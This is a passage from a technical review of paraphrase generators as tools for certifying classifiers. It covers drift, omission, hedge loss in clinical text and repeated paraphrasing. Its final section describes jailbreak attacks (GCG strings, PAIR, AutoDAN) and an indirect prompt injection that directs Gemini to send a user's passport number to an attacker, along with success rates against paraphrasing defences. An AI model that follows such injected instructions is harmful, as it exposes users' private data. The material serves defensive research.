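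Drift is also a bigger problem for a certificate than for an audit. An audit can use a single valid paraphrase of a sentence, but a certificate over the raw outputs covers all of them. When Chataigner and colleagues had DeepSeek substitute synonyms, 98 percent of sentences got at least one valid paraphrase, but only 62 percent of all outputs were valid. If each of five outputs is valid with probability 0.62, independently of the others, all five are valid only 9 percent of the time. An invalid output has not necessarily changed the meaning, because the validity checks also cover naturalness and whether the output followed the prompt.

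The harm from drift depends on which label the certificate fixes. Casadio and colleagues point out that a filter that certifies a region as dangerous blocks any harmless texts inside it, which is a nuisance, while one that certifies a region as safe lets through any dangerous texts inside it. The pharmacy's classifier certifies instructions as safe, so drift could hurt someone.

### Sets that belong to another text

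In omission and tidying, the generator drops odd or rare parts of the input and rewords the rest. Given the dosage instruction, it might produce "Take one dose a day and avoid alcohol" and "Have your daily dose, but don't drink". These are good paraphrases of each other, so a similarity check among them would find nothing wrong. But S(x) now lies around a more ordinary text that omits 2.5 mg, the number that decides whether the instruction is safe. The certificate shows only that the classifier is stable around that text.

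The consequences are worse in a system that votes over paraphrases. An instruction to take 25 mg could also become "Take one dose a day", and the vote would unanimously label the instruction safe. In a real example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" It corrected the spelling but dropped the question that the classifier is supposed to detect. Tidying may help if the odd part of the input is a string that an attacker added.

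A generator can also return unrelated fluent output, such as "Keep this medicine in a cool, dry place." Whether certification passes then depends mostly on how common the label is. If the classifier labels 95 percent of pharmacy messages safe, five unrelated messages drawn at random will all get that label 77 percent of the time. If it labels half of them safe, the figure is 3 percent. A pass therefore mostly reflects how often the classifier assigns that label and gives almost no information about x.

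The last failure, change of task, affects prompted language models. The prompt contains both the request to paraphrase and the text, and the model may respond to the text instead of paraphrasing it. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models are especially prone to this when the text contains a question, and that Llama 3.1 70B scored zero at rewriting story summaries that ended in one. For the dosage instruction, a model might reply, "I can't give medical advice. Please ask your pharmacist." The pharmacy's classifier would probably label this reply safe, so certification would pass on a set that contains no rewording of the instruction.

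A certification system that discards refusals can certify an input without testing any paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues dropped 31 of 52,966 benchmark questions because the paraphraser refused them, typically over explicit content, with little effect on their averages. But if a certification system discards every output for an input, only the original x is left, and it passes automatically unless the system treats the empty result as a failure. Paraphrasers also tend to refuse the kind of text that a safety filter is meant to catch.

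Synonym lists avoid some of these problems. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) certifies classifiers over sets of word substitutions. These sets are narrow and can still contain drift, but they can't include a paraphrase that omits the dose, refuses the request or adds text about storage.

| Failure | Coverage | Validity | Does certification tend to pass? | What a pass means |
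|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost none, if x has other wordings | Full | Always | The classifier gives x the label it gives x |
| Narrowness | Low | High | More often than over a full set | The label survives trivial edits |
| Drift | Can be high | Reduced | Less often if the classifier notices the changed meaning | The label may stay the same where it should change |
| Omission and tidying | Almost none | Low | Often, if the tidied text gets the same label as x | The label is stable around a more ordinary text |
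| Unrelated fluent output | None beyond x | Almost none | Only if the label is very common | The classifier gives most texts this label |
| Change of task | None beyond x | Almost none | Depends on the label of the answer or refusal; always if the system discards them and keeps x | The reply happens to get the same label as x, or x was tested alone |

A generator can fail in several of these ways on the same input. If it produces four copies of the input and one paraphrase that states an overdose, the certificate depends entirely on the paraphrase with the overdose.

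### Why a high certified rate can be a bad sign

Suppose a generator copies a share c of inputs, and the classifier passes on a share p of the others. The certified rate is:

c + (1 − c)p

In an invented example, everyday messages have c = 0.05 and p = 0.6, which gives a certified rate of 62 percent. On technical messages, the generator might copy far more often and the classifier might be less stable. If c = 0.7 and p = 0.4 for those messages, the certified rate rises to 82 percent, even though the system handles them worse.

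Casadio and colleagues measured a similar effect with regions of different sizes. They embedded 989 medical questions, drew a box around each embedding, and counted how many boxes a verifier could prove to have a single label. To estimate coverage, they then generated 11,209 altered versions of the questions and counted how many fell inside at least one box.

| Box around each question | Boxes verified | Altered versions inside a box |
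|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 0.005 in each direction | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Fixed size, 0.05 in each direction | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Drawn around the question and generated variants of it | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The boxes with the best certified rate contained ten of the 11,209 altered versions. Casadio and colleagues call choosing boxes by that rate alone "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", and they argue that researchers should always report coverage alongside it. Because the altered versions included misspellings and deleted words, the smallest boxes rarely held even a question with a typo, and the 28 percent figures are weak evidence of how well boxes cover free rewordings.

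The smallest boxes had a fixed size, so they don't directly test a generator that copies its input. But if every paraphrase is a copy, a box drawn around the question and its paraphrases shrinks to a single point, which is even smaller. A higher certified rate doesn't always come from lower coverage. In the last row, boxes fitted to generated variants passed ten times as often as the larger fixed boxes, with about the same coverage. This kind of improvement can't be distinguished from copying by the certified rate alone.

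### Texts that have no paraphrase

A password cannot be reworded. If x is "Tr7-kelp-09", then M(x) = {x}, and a generator that returns x unchanged has perfect coverage and validity. The certificate is as trivial as it is for a copied dosage instruction, but no paraphrase is missing from it. Penalizing copying would be a mistake here, since the score in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* gives the only correct output a 0.

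Formulas and quotations are less clear. "a² + b² = c²" can become "c² = a² + b²" or a sentence about the sides of a right triangle. These are equivalent if the classifier is meant to check the mathematics, but not if it is meant to check the notation. A quotation can become reported speech, which keeps the speaker's point but loses the exact words. Even the password has equivalents for some purposes. A filter that stops staff from leaking it should also catch "capital T, r, seven, dash, kelp", which reveals the same secret, so a set containing only the password is too small for that filter.

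Most texts mix parts that allow many wordings with parts that allow few. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* notes that a good paraphrase should copy names and other key information word for word. In the dosage instruction, "2.5 mg" has few equivalents, while the warning about alcohol has many, so a paraphrase generator should keep the dose and vary everything else. One safeguard that Chataigner and colleagues use suits this case. They instruct the model not to change any words in brackets. But this requires someone to bracket the right words first, which nobody has done for a message that has just arrived.

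The size of S(x) therefore can't show whether the generator failed. A set with one member is correct for a password but badly incomplete for a dosage instruction, and telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of M(x), which the generator was supposed to provide. A pharmacist could easily say that the dosage instruction has other wordings, but an automated system has no such reference. The problem is hardest with unfamiliar text, because a generator that has rarely encountered surgical abbreviations may treat a string of them as being as fixed as a password.

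### Labels that depend on wording

For some classifiers, a perfect paraphrase should change the label. "I got your email" and "I have received your email" mean the same thing, but a formality classifier should label them differently. The same applies to classifiers that detect a dialect, a slur or a copied passage. A certificate over accurate paraphrases would then require the same label where the labels should differ. Drift has the same effect, but here the generator has made no mistake.

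S(x) is supposed to contain the texts on which the classifier should give the same answer, and having the same meaning is only a proxy for that. Suppose the pharmacy's regulator requires the exact words "Do not drink alcohol", and a second classifier checks that every instruction contains them. "Avoid alcohol" keeps the meaning but breaks the rule. For this classifier, the paraphraser should leave the warning unchanged, and twenty fluent, accurate rewordings of the warning would be a worse perturbation set than a single exact copy.

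## How paraphrase models handle technical and unfamiliar text

How often a generator copies a text, drifts from its meaning or tidies it up depends partly on the text. Older paraphrasers, trained on pairs of sentences, failed on unfamiliar text in ways any reader could spot. Current language models seldom fail so visibly, but they often change how certain a medical or scientific statement sounds, and sometimes drop or alter its numbers, while the sentence still reads well.

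### Paraphrasers trained on sentence pairs

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposable Neural Paraphrase Generation*, tested how paraphrasers perform on a collection of text they weren't trained on. They used 100,000 pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as duplicates, and 500,000 pairs from WikiAnswers, a noisier collection gathered automatically. They trained several models on each collection and tested them on both, using the word-overlap score BLEU.

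| Model | Quora test, trained on Quora | Quora test, trained on WikiAnswers | WikiAnswers test, trained on WikiAnswers | WikiAnswers test, trained on Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, an older network that can copy words | 22.7 | 7.0 | 39.4 | 27.9 |
| Transformer that can copy words | 24.8 | 8.2 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| Li and colleagues' model | 25.0 | 10.0 | 41.6 | 31.8 |
| The same model after adaptation | – | 17.0 | – | 35.1 |

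WikiAnswers and Quora both consist of everyday questions, but models trained on WikiAnswers scored 60 to 70 percent lower on Quora than the same models trained on Quora. The loss was about a quarter when models trained on Quora were tested on WikiAnswers.

Li and colleagues' model separates the frame of a sentence from its specific phrases. It can turn the frame "what is the reason of x" into "what makes x happen", whatever x is. They expected frames to carry over to new text better than phrases do, so they adapted the model using only questions from the new collection, without paraphrases of them. They retrained the part of the model that labels words as frame or phrase, rewarding it when the frames it found resembled those in the old collection. The adapted model then reworded the frame and copied the phrases.

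Six people ranked paraphrases of 120 Quora questions from 1 (best) to 4, judging readability, accuracy and difference from the input. The adapted model had an average rank of 1.79, compared with 1.48 for the reference paraphrases and 3.13 for the unadapted model. A rival method, which also used unpaired questions from the new collection, came last at 3.22. It turned "what is the easiest business to start?" into "what is business?", and a question about the key ignition of a 1988 Chevy Celebrity into "how do you change a 1988 in a 1988 chevy?"

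Some of the adapted model's improvement came from copying. Adaptation closed 46 percent of the gap to the model trained on Quora as measured by BLEU, which rewards copied words, but only 28 percent as measured by iBLEU, which deducts points for repeating the input. Li and colleagues concede that the method makes the paraphrases less diverse. Rewording only the text around technical terms would protect those terms from drift, but a certificate based on such paraphrases would cover a narrow set.

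*Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* reports that scores fall much less when the collection changes. It uses its own metric, BERT-iBLEU, which penalises copying by taking a weighted harmonic mean of similarity and new wording. If either part is zero, the whole score is zero, so an exact copy gets zero. The similarity part compares words in context and gives rare words more weight. Where two annotators agreed on which of two paraphrases was better, BERT-iBLEU scored that one higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for BLEU.

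On Quora questions, the paper's model had a BERT-iBLEU score of 83.1 after training on Quora and 82.5 after training on ParaNMT, the corpus made by translating Czech. On ParaNMT sentences, it scored 78.0 after training on ParaNMT and 76.8 after training on Quora. CorruptLM, a baseline trained on Quora, scored 61.5 on Quora but only 39.7 on ParaNMT. The paper gives no score for CorruptLM trained on ParaNMT, so part of that drop may be because ParaNMT is harder. The paper also used BERT-iBLEU to select training examples for its own model, which probably raised that model's scores. Still, both models started from pretrained language models, so pretraining alone did not make a paraphraser robust.

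The Quora and ParaNMT corpora both consist of everyday English. A typical Quora question is about the best way to reduce belly and arm fat, and one ParaNMT sentence reads "You can seduce enemy soldiers, though." A model's ability to transfer between these corpora is not evidence that it can paraphrase surgical notes or contracts.

Changing a number or place name is sometimes acceptable in a paraphrase. Sokolov and Filimonov (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation For Paraphrase Generation*, built a paraphraser to expand the lists of sample commands that developers write for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They trained their model first to translate United Nations and European Parliament text, then to paraphrase using a million pairs of Alexa commands. The model treated numbers as interchangeable, and city names too, because their embeddings were close together. Sokolov and Filimonov welcomed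 these substitutions because a request for a flight to a different city is still a request for a flight, but the same kind of substitution in a dosage instruction could be fatal.

Researchers tried replacing names with placeholders before paraphrasing and restoring the originals afterwards. For an app that sells tickets, they compared the generated commands with what real users had said. Without placeholders, the generated commands covered 27 percent of the word pairs in users' commands, up from 4 percent before paraphrasing, but errors in recognising names and other details rose by 44 percent. With placeholders, those errors rose by 2.5 percent, but coverage reached only 12 percent, partly because the model produced fewer sentences.

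### Lost and added hedges

Language models can paraphrase a radiology report without special training, and the result is nearly always fluent. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the paraphrase is also as certain as the original. They had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original.

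The stated certainty changed in 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 24 to 38 percent of the radiology paraphrases. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For example, one radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

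These rates include shifts that many readers would miss. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the consensus better than the average person did, so it is a reasonable judge of a rather vague quality. But a classifier that separates suspected from confirmed diagnoses depends on this quality, and its perturbation set could easily contain paraphrases that belong in the other class.

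The obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Making the models always choose the most likely next word increased the distortion. With instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the level of certainty, 40 percent of scientific paraphrases still changed the level of certainty, down from 51 percent. These changes lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. Larger models were not reliably better. On radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty 27 percent of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 29 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so 19 percent of the time and its mini version only 11 percent.

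Models distorted the radiology sentences less than the scientific findings, which does not fit well with the idea that they do worse on text they have not seen. No model can have read about a particular patient's X-ray before. Belem and colleagues suggest that scientific findings resemble claims in the training data, so models replace the careful wording with more familiar wording. This explanation is plausible but unproven. They tested a related idea, that models strengthen claims they treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

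Models lose more information when they are asked to do more than paraphrase. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) had three models summarise clinical text for other clinicians and rewrite it for patients. Under the basic prompts, the models kept between 33 and 55 percent of the clinical statements that the benchmark tracks. Of those they kept, only 34 to 46 percent had the right level of uncertainty, and 38 to 45 percent had become definite. These rates of loss and error are too high to apply to plain paraphrasing, because both tasks encourage the model to cut and simplify, but they are relevant to a generator with a prompt such as "say this in simpler words".

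A model can also broaden a claim without changing its hedges. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts a change from past to present tense as one way this happens. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" turns a claim about the people in a study into a claim about patients in general. A paraphraser would probably treat the two sentences as equivalent.

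The newest models can err in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and asked for versions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra added unsupported qualifications to almost every paragraph that analysed results, and it retracted 8 percent of the authors' claims. Two doctoral students compared a sample of its rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements. In a perturbation set, even a justified correction is drift, because it changes the meaning of the original.

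When Liao and colleagues asked the same 12 models only to polish a paragraph, none of them added unsupported qualifications. This is the best evidence that a current model can leave technical claims alone. But asking for a scientifically accurate revision, with no mention of reviewers, brought back about 80 percent of GPT-6-astra's added qualifications. A designer who adds "be scientifically accurate" to a paraphrase prompt to prevent drift might therefore cause it.

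### Numbers, terms and missing facts

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested whether detectors of machine-written text keep working as models change. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. Depending on the version, rewrites kept an average of 75 to 90 percent of the numbers in the original and 70 to 87 percent of the capitalised terms, such as names and acronyms.

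The averages for preserving numbers are inflated because about a third of the abstracts contain no numbers and count as perfect. Without these abstracts, the averages are roughly 63 to 86 percent. But the method also exaggerates the losses. It counts a change from 0.37 to 37% as a lost number. The models also reduced each abstract to bullet points and then expanded those into an abstract for general readers, rather than paraphrasing it directly. Leaving out details is reasonable in that task.

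Newer versions were not consistently more faithful. Muse-Glimmer, from August 2026, kept the most numbers, but Qwen2.5, from 2024, kept the most terms, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the fewest terms. Embedding similarity did not reveal these losses. Llama 4 Maverick kept the fewest numbers, yet its rewrites still averaged about 0.9 or more in similarity to the originals. Pairs of unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 would admit most rewrites from every version.

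Other work is more encouraging. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the records of children with suspected appendicitis as first-person accounts. The researchers checked 31 accounts by hand, comparing about 20 facts in each with the original data, and found 21 errors in roughly 620 checks, or 3.4 percent. The rate was low, but 17 of the 31 accounts contained at least one error.

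A certificate covers every text in its set, so the number of facts in each text matters. If errors were independent and equally likely in each account, a set of five such accounts would be free of errors only about 2 percent of the time. By contrast, at an error rate of 3.4 percent per fact, five paraphrases of a message with one number would all keep the number 84 percent of the time. Long technical documents are therefore harder than short technical questions, even for a model that makes few mistakes per fact.

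Paraphrase models also leave facts out of long texts. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) broke clinical notes into facts and compared them with the facts in rephrased versions. In one test on notes of more than 2,000 words, 90 percent of the facts in the rephrased notes were correct, but those notes contained only 31 percent of the facts in the originals. Rephrasing the notes in chunks raised that share to 79 percent but lowered the share of correct facts to 87 percent. A reader with a background in medical informatics also found that models handled shorthand poorly and sometimes mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates. They occasionally made up names and dates where the source notes had blanked them out.

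Paraphrase models sometimes invent details that are typical of a genre. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had 12 models rewrite patients' first-person accounts of their symptoms, which were based on medical exam questions. For the accounts in the most distinctive voices, 34 percent of rewrites gave an age in years that the patient had not mentioned, typically about eight years off. Depending on the voice, 8 to 29 percent of rewrites contained an invented vital sign, lab value or dose. The rate of invention ranged from 5 percent for one 12-billion-parameter model to 39 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. These are small models, and better ones probably invent less. The paper's explanation is that the models add what a clinical case description "should" contain. About one in eight invented values matched the original exam question, so the models sometimes seem to have memorized the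 case.

Such rewrites are a problem for a certificate because they tidy a patient's unusual account into a typical one and add facts that could change the correct label. An invented normal temperature, for example, gives a triage classifier some reason to treat the case as less urgent.

### Dialect, mathematics, code and law

When paraphrasing everyday English, models more often fail to follow the instruction or produce unnatural wording than change the meaning. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators check 4,452 paraphrases, of five types, that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 had made of short sentences about people. For four of the types, most errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as swapping in a synonym when the task was only to turn an active sentence into a passive one. Only 33 percent of GPT-4o's changes between active and passive were valid, and 39 percent of DeepSeek's.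 For synonyms, the most common error was unnatural wording. Annotators judged 62 percent of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases valid, but that figure is rough because the two main annotators agreed only slightly better than chance about synonyms.

One of the five types was conversion into African American English. The annotators had no expertise in the dialect, so their verdicts on it are weak evidence. The automatic filter rejected sentences to which an older language model assigned low probability, and this check made the filter less accurate on the dialect. Chataigner and colleagues suspect that the older model is biased against the dialect's features. A certification system with a similar filter would discard valid paraphrases in the dialect, so its certificates would cover the dialect's speakers less well.

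The evidence on mathematics is indirect. The same researchers paraphrased exam questions and measured how the accuracy of other models changed. Switching between active and passive voice cut one model's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12 percent. Either the model is sensitive to wording or the paraphrases changed the problems. Nobody annotated the algebra questions, but the second explanation is a serious possibility because fewer than half of the active–passive changes that passed the filter on everyday sentences were valid.

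The paper does not test code, but it names code as a domain where language "cannot be easily rephrased". A program can have many equivalents, but checking that two programs are equivalent takes a different skill from checking that two sentences are.

Changing one word in a legal text can change its meaning entirely. In an example from *LexFlip* (2026), replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") in a French legal text turns a duty into a discretion, while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Word-overlap scores barely change. According to *LexFlip*, only one annotated resource is known, in any language, for judging whether a rewrite preserves legal meaning, which makes the error rate of legal paraphrases hard to estimate.

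None of these studies measures how faithfully models paraphrase text in languages with little training data. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* found that a model trained almost entirely on English could paraphrase in several other languages, and it gives an example in German, but one example doesn't show how often the model fails outside English.

### Paraphrasing the same text repeatedly

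Repeatedly feeding a model's paraphrases back to it can show which wordings it tends to produce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, did this for 15 rounds with eight models on English sentences and four on Chinese. The wording settled into a cycle of two, in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier, although the researchers had expected it to drift.

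They measured the cycle with:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. If the model alternated between exactly two texts, τ would be 1. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster originally described 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". By round seven the phrase was "dominating the minority". It changed to "overpowering the minority" in round eight and back to "dominating the minority" in round nine.

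The procedure encouraged convergence because the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round. But the cycle persisted when they sampled more randomly, and when they switched among four models or four prompts. Other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over successive rounds, so the models apparently favor some of the same wordings.

This makes it harder to enlarge a perturbation set. A designer might paraphrase the paraphrases to get a thousand texts from one input, or use several generators to add variety. If the texts gather around the same few wordings, a thousand may cover little more than the first ten. A message in blunt slang or clinical shorthand starts far from those wordings, so its paraphrases could all be unlike most of its real rewordings. Wang and colleagues drew their English texts from several domains but did not report whether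 technical text behaves differently.

Belem and colleagues compared scientific findings with radiology sentences over five rounds of paraphrasing. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty happened in the first round. For radiology sentences, the shift towards greater certainty continued in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. These sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, so there were more hedges to remove. A set built from repeated paraphrases of a radiology report would therefore drift towards definite diagnoses as it grew.

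### Whether any text is still out of domain

General-purpose models have been trained on so much text that the term "out-of-domain" arguably hardly applies to them. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, the models refused none of 92,000 requests to rewrite scientific abstracts, and only 47 outputs were empty or cut off. Nothing in the recent studies resembles "what is business?" The low error rate in the appendicitis records and the absence of new qualifications in polished papers both suggest that a good model can handle specialised text when the request is modest.

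The other view is that failures have become rarer but harder to see. The old failures were obvious. A reader can reject "how do you change a 1988 in a 1988 chevy?" without specialist knowledge, and a fluency check would probably catch it too. But a reader can reject a paraphrase that states a possible diagnosis as fact only by comparing it with the original and knowing that the lost "may" matters.

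The second view fits the evidence better, although "rarer" is too strong for hedges. A quarter or more of radiology paraphrases changed the level of certainty, and nobody ran the older paraphrasers on the same sentences for comparison. The evidence also gives little support to the idea that unfamiliar subjects cause the failures. Errors seem to depend more on features of the text, such as hedges, shorthand and length, and on what the prompt asks for. A designer would learn more by testing a generator on texts with those features than by guessing which subjects were missing from its training data.

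The choice of generator matters even on familiar text. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored paraphrases of general-knowledge questions on how often they kept the meaning and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how varied they were. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 99 percent of the time but scored only 0.48 for variety, because it tended to produce near copies. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for variety but kept the meaning only 65 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both, at 96 percent and 0.88, although it also judged whether the meaning was kept. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, certificates for these questions would be easy to obtain but would cover little variation in wording.

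Nearly all the recent evidence on technical text concerns validity, not coverage. To measure coverage, researchers would need to collect the ways doctors, patients or lawyers actually reword the same message and compare them with the model's output. Sokolov and Filimonov made this kind of comparison for Alexa commands in 2019, but none of the studies of scientific, clinical or legal text did. A generator could therefore pass every validity test on clinical text and still leave out most of the wordings patients use.

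## How paraphrase models handle adversarial text

Security researchers use paraphrase models' failures as a defence. They put a paraphraser in front of a chatbot or classifier and rely on the rewording to remove the attack from the message. Several of these defences do well in tests, but they work because the paraphraser does not reproduce its input faithfully, which a certificate requires it to do.

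### Describing and filtering

Suppose an attacker takes the question "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" and adds a string of nonsense to the end that makes the medical filter label it non-medical. The original text, x, is the question alone, and the received text, x', is the question with the string. A generator that describes x' returns variations of x', such as reworded questions that still end in a similar string. A generator that filters x' returns ordinary text, such as "Can I drink wine with these pills?"

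*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes generators that filter out adversarial changes, which a defence needs, from those that describe the text, which a certificate needs. The paper introduces ATINTER, a model that rewrites text before a classifier reads it, with the goal of "removing the perturbation instead of just preserving the meaning".

How much the two goals differ depends on the attack. If the attacker only swaps a common word for a rare synonym, x and x' mean the same, so a filter that returns x has also produced a valid paraphrase of x'. If the attacker adds a nonsense string to a question, the string means nothing to a human reader, so the plain question is still a fair paraphrase. But a set of plain questions contains no texts with such a string, and those are the texts that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker instead wraps the question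 in a story about two characters in a novel, the story has meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it, while a filter has to delete it.

Bayes' rule shows why filtering should work better on strings than on stories. An ideal filter would look for the text t that most probably existed before anyone tampered with it:

P(t | x') ∝ P(t) · P(x' | t)

P(t) is how common t is as ordinary text, and P(x' | t) is the chance that t would arrive as x'. As an invented example, suppose untampered text nearly always arrives unchanged, and the chance of someone turning the plain question into exactly this x' is 10⁻¹². If x' contains a nonsense string that makes it 10¹⁸ times rarer than the plain question, the rule favours the plain question by a million to one. If x' instead contains a fluent story that makes it only 10⁶ times rarer, the rule favours leaving x' alone by a million to one. A language model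 asked to paraphrase does not calculate these probabilities, but its training on ordinary text pushes it in the same direction.

### Removing nonsense strings

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing against jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The attack they used, GCG, runs an automated search for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and appends it to a harmful request. They had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before passing it to one of three small chatbots, hoping the paraphrase would preserve natural instructions but reproduce the string too inaccurately for the attack to work.

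| Chatbot | Attack success with the string | With the string, after paraphrasing | Plain request without a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The last column matters because removing the string can only turn the prompt back into a plain request. Paraphrasing cancelled the string's whole effect on Vicuna and 97 percent of it on Guanaco. Alpaca answered 95 percent of harmful requests without any string, so the attack had almost no effect to remove, and the apparent failure there is almost no evidence about filtering.

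Alpaca's rate even fell below 95 percent, because GPT-3.5 sometimes identified a request as harmful and refused to paraphrase it. Such a refusal is the change of task that can make a certificate meaningless, but it helps as a defence because an attack then has to get past two models. On Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

Paraphrasing harmless prompts made the chatbots' answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, answer quality fell by about 10 percent for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, so the chatbot received the answer as its prompt, and Vicuna would reply by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the drop. They also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which may have cut some instructions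 short. They suggest paraphrasing mainly prompts that a detector, such as a perplexity filter, has already flagged.

These models are all old, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. A paraphraser with no special training removed nearly all the effect of strings found by a compute-intensive search.

### Less faithful rewriting removes more attacks

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the single paraphrase with a vote. Their method, SemanticSmooth, has the chatbot itself rewrite the prompt several times, using seven kinds of rewriting:

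- correcting the spelling
- putting the verbs in the past tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating the prompt into French
- summarising it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it as markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists

The chatbot answers every version, another model judges which answers are refusals, and the system returns one of the answers from the majority side.

A small network chooses which kinds of rewriting to use for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 prompts from each of two attacks and 50 harmless prompts, rewarding it when the chatbot refused the attacks and answered the harmless prompts correctly. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. Ji, Hou and colleagues published a version under the same title in 2025, which covers partly different attacks and benchmarks.

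This table gives results for the chatbot Vicuna-13B. PAIR uses one language model to write fluent attacks on another, and AutoDAN automatically refines human-written jailbreaks.

| Rewriting | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Correcting the spelling | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
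| Summarising | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Choice by the trained network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Summarising, the least faithful of the three single methods shown, removed the most attacks and did the most damage to harmless prompts. A summary can leave out the fictional setting that gets a chatbot to explain a crime, but it can also leave out a user's request for an answer in lower case.

The trained network largely avoids this trade-off on Vicuna. It tends to summarise or reformat attacks and to change only spelling or tense in harmless prompts, so only its paraphrases of ordinary text stay faithful to the original. The same protection reduced Llama-2's performance more, with the share of requirements met on harmless prompts falling from 44.7 to 31.1 percent. The protection was weaker when Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the defended system. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded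 34 percent of the time and AutoDAN 42 percent, compared with 76 and 90 percent without a defence.

A paraphrase model can turn a nonsense string into a readable instruction instead of dropping it. Ji and colleagues read Vicuna's paraphrases of 100 prompts with GCG strings and found that Vicuna had dropped the string in 17 and turned it into an instruction in the other 83. These instructions included answering in a particular format (25 prompts), in the style of computer code (23) or in a certain tone (17). To check whether these instructions were meaningful, Ji and colleagues showed people two paraphrases and an answer that Vicuna had given to one of the original prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

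So Vicuna was partly describing the string, and its description reflected an effect the string had on its answers. But paraphrasing still cut the attack's success to 12 percent, presumably because the attack depended on the exact tokens as well as on what they conveyed. GPT-3.5 ignored the string in most of the prompts that Jain and colleagues paraphrased, possibly because a string tuned on Vicuna conveys more to Vicuna than to another model. One generator can therefore loosely describe an adversarial string while another removes it, and a designer would have to read the outputs to know which happened.

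### Fluent attacks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing against a different threat in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar invitation that an assistant will later read. In these tests, the instructions told Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. A second model paraphrased the retrieved text before it reached Gemini.

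The evaluation used three automated attacks. Beam Search adds a run of random-looking tokens to its instructions, while Actor Critic and TAP use ordinary language. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found.

| Model and defence | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defence | 84.4% | 97.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing | 0% | 1% | 40% |
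| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no defence | 98.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paraphrasing | 17.6% | 53.0% | 77.4% |
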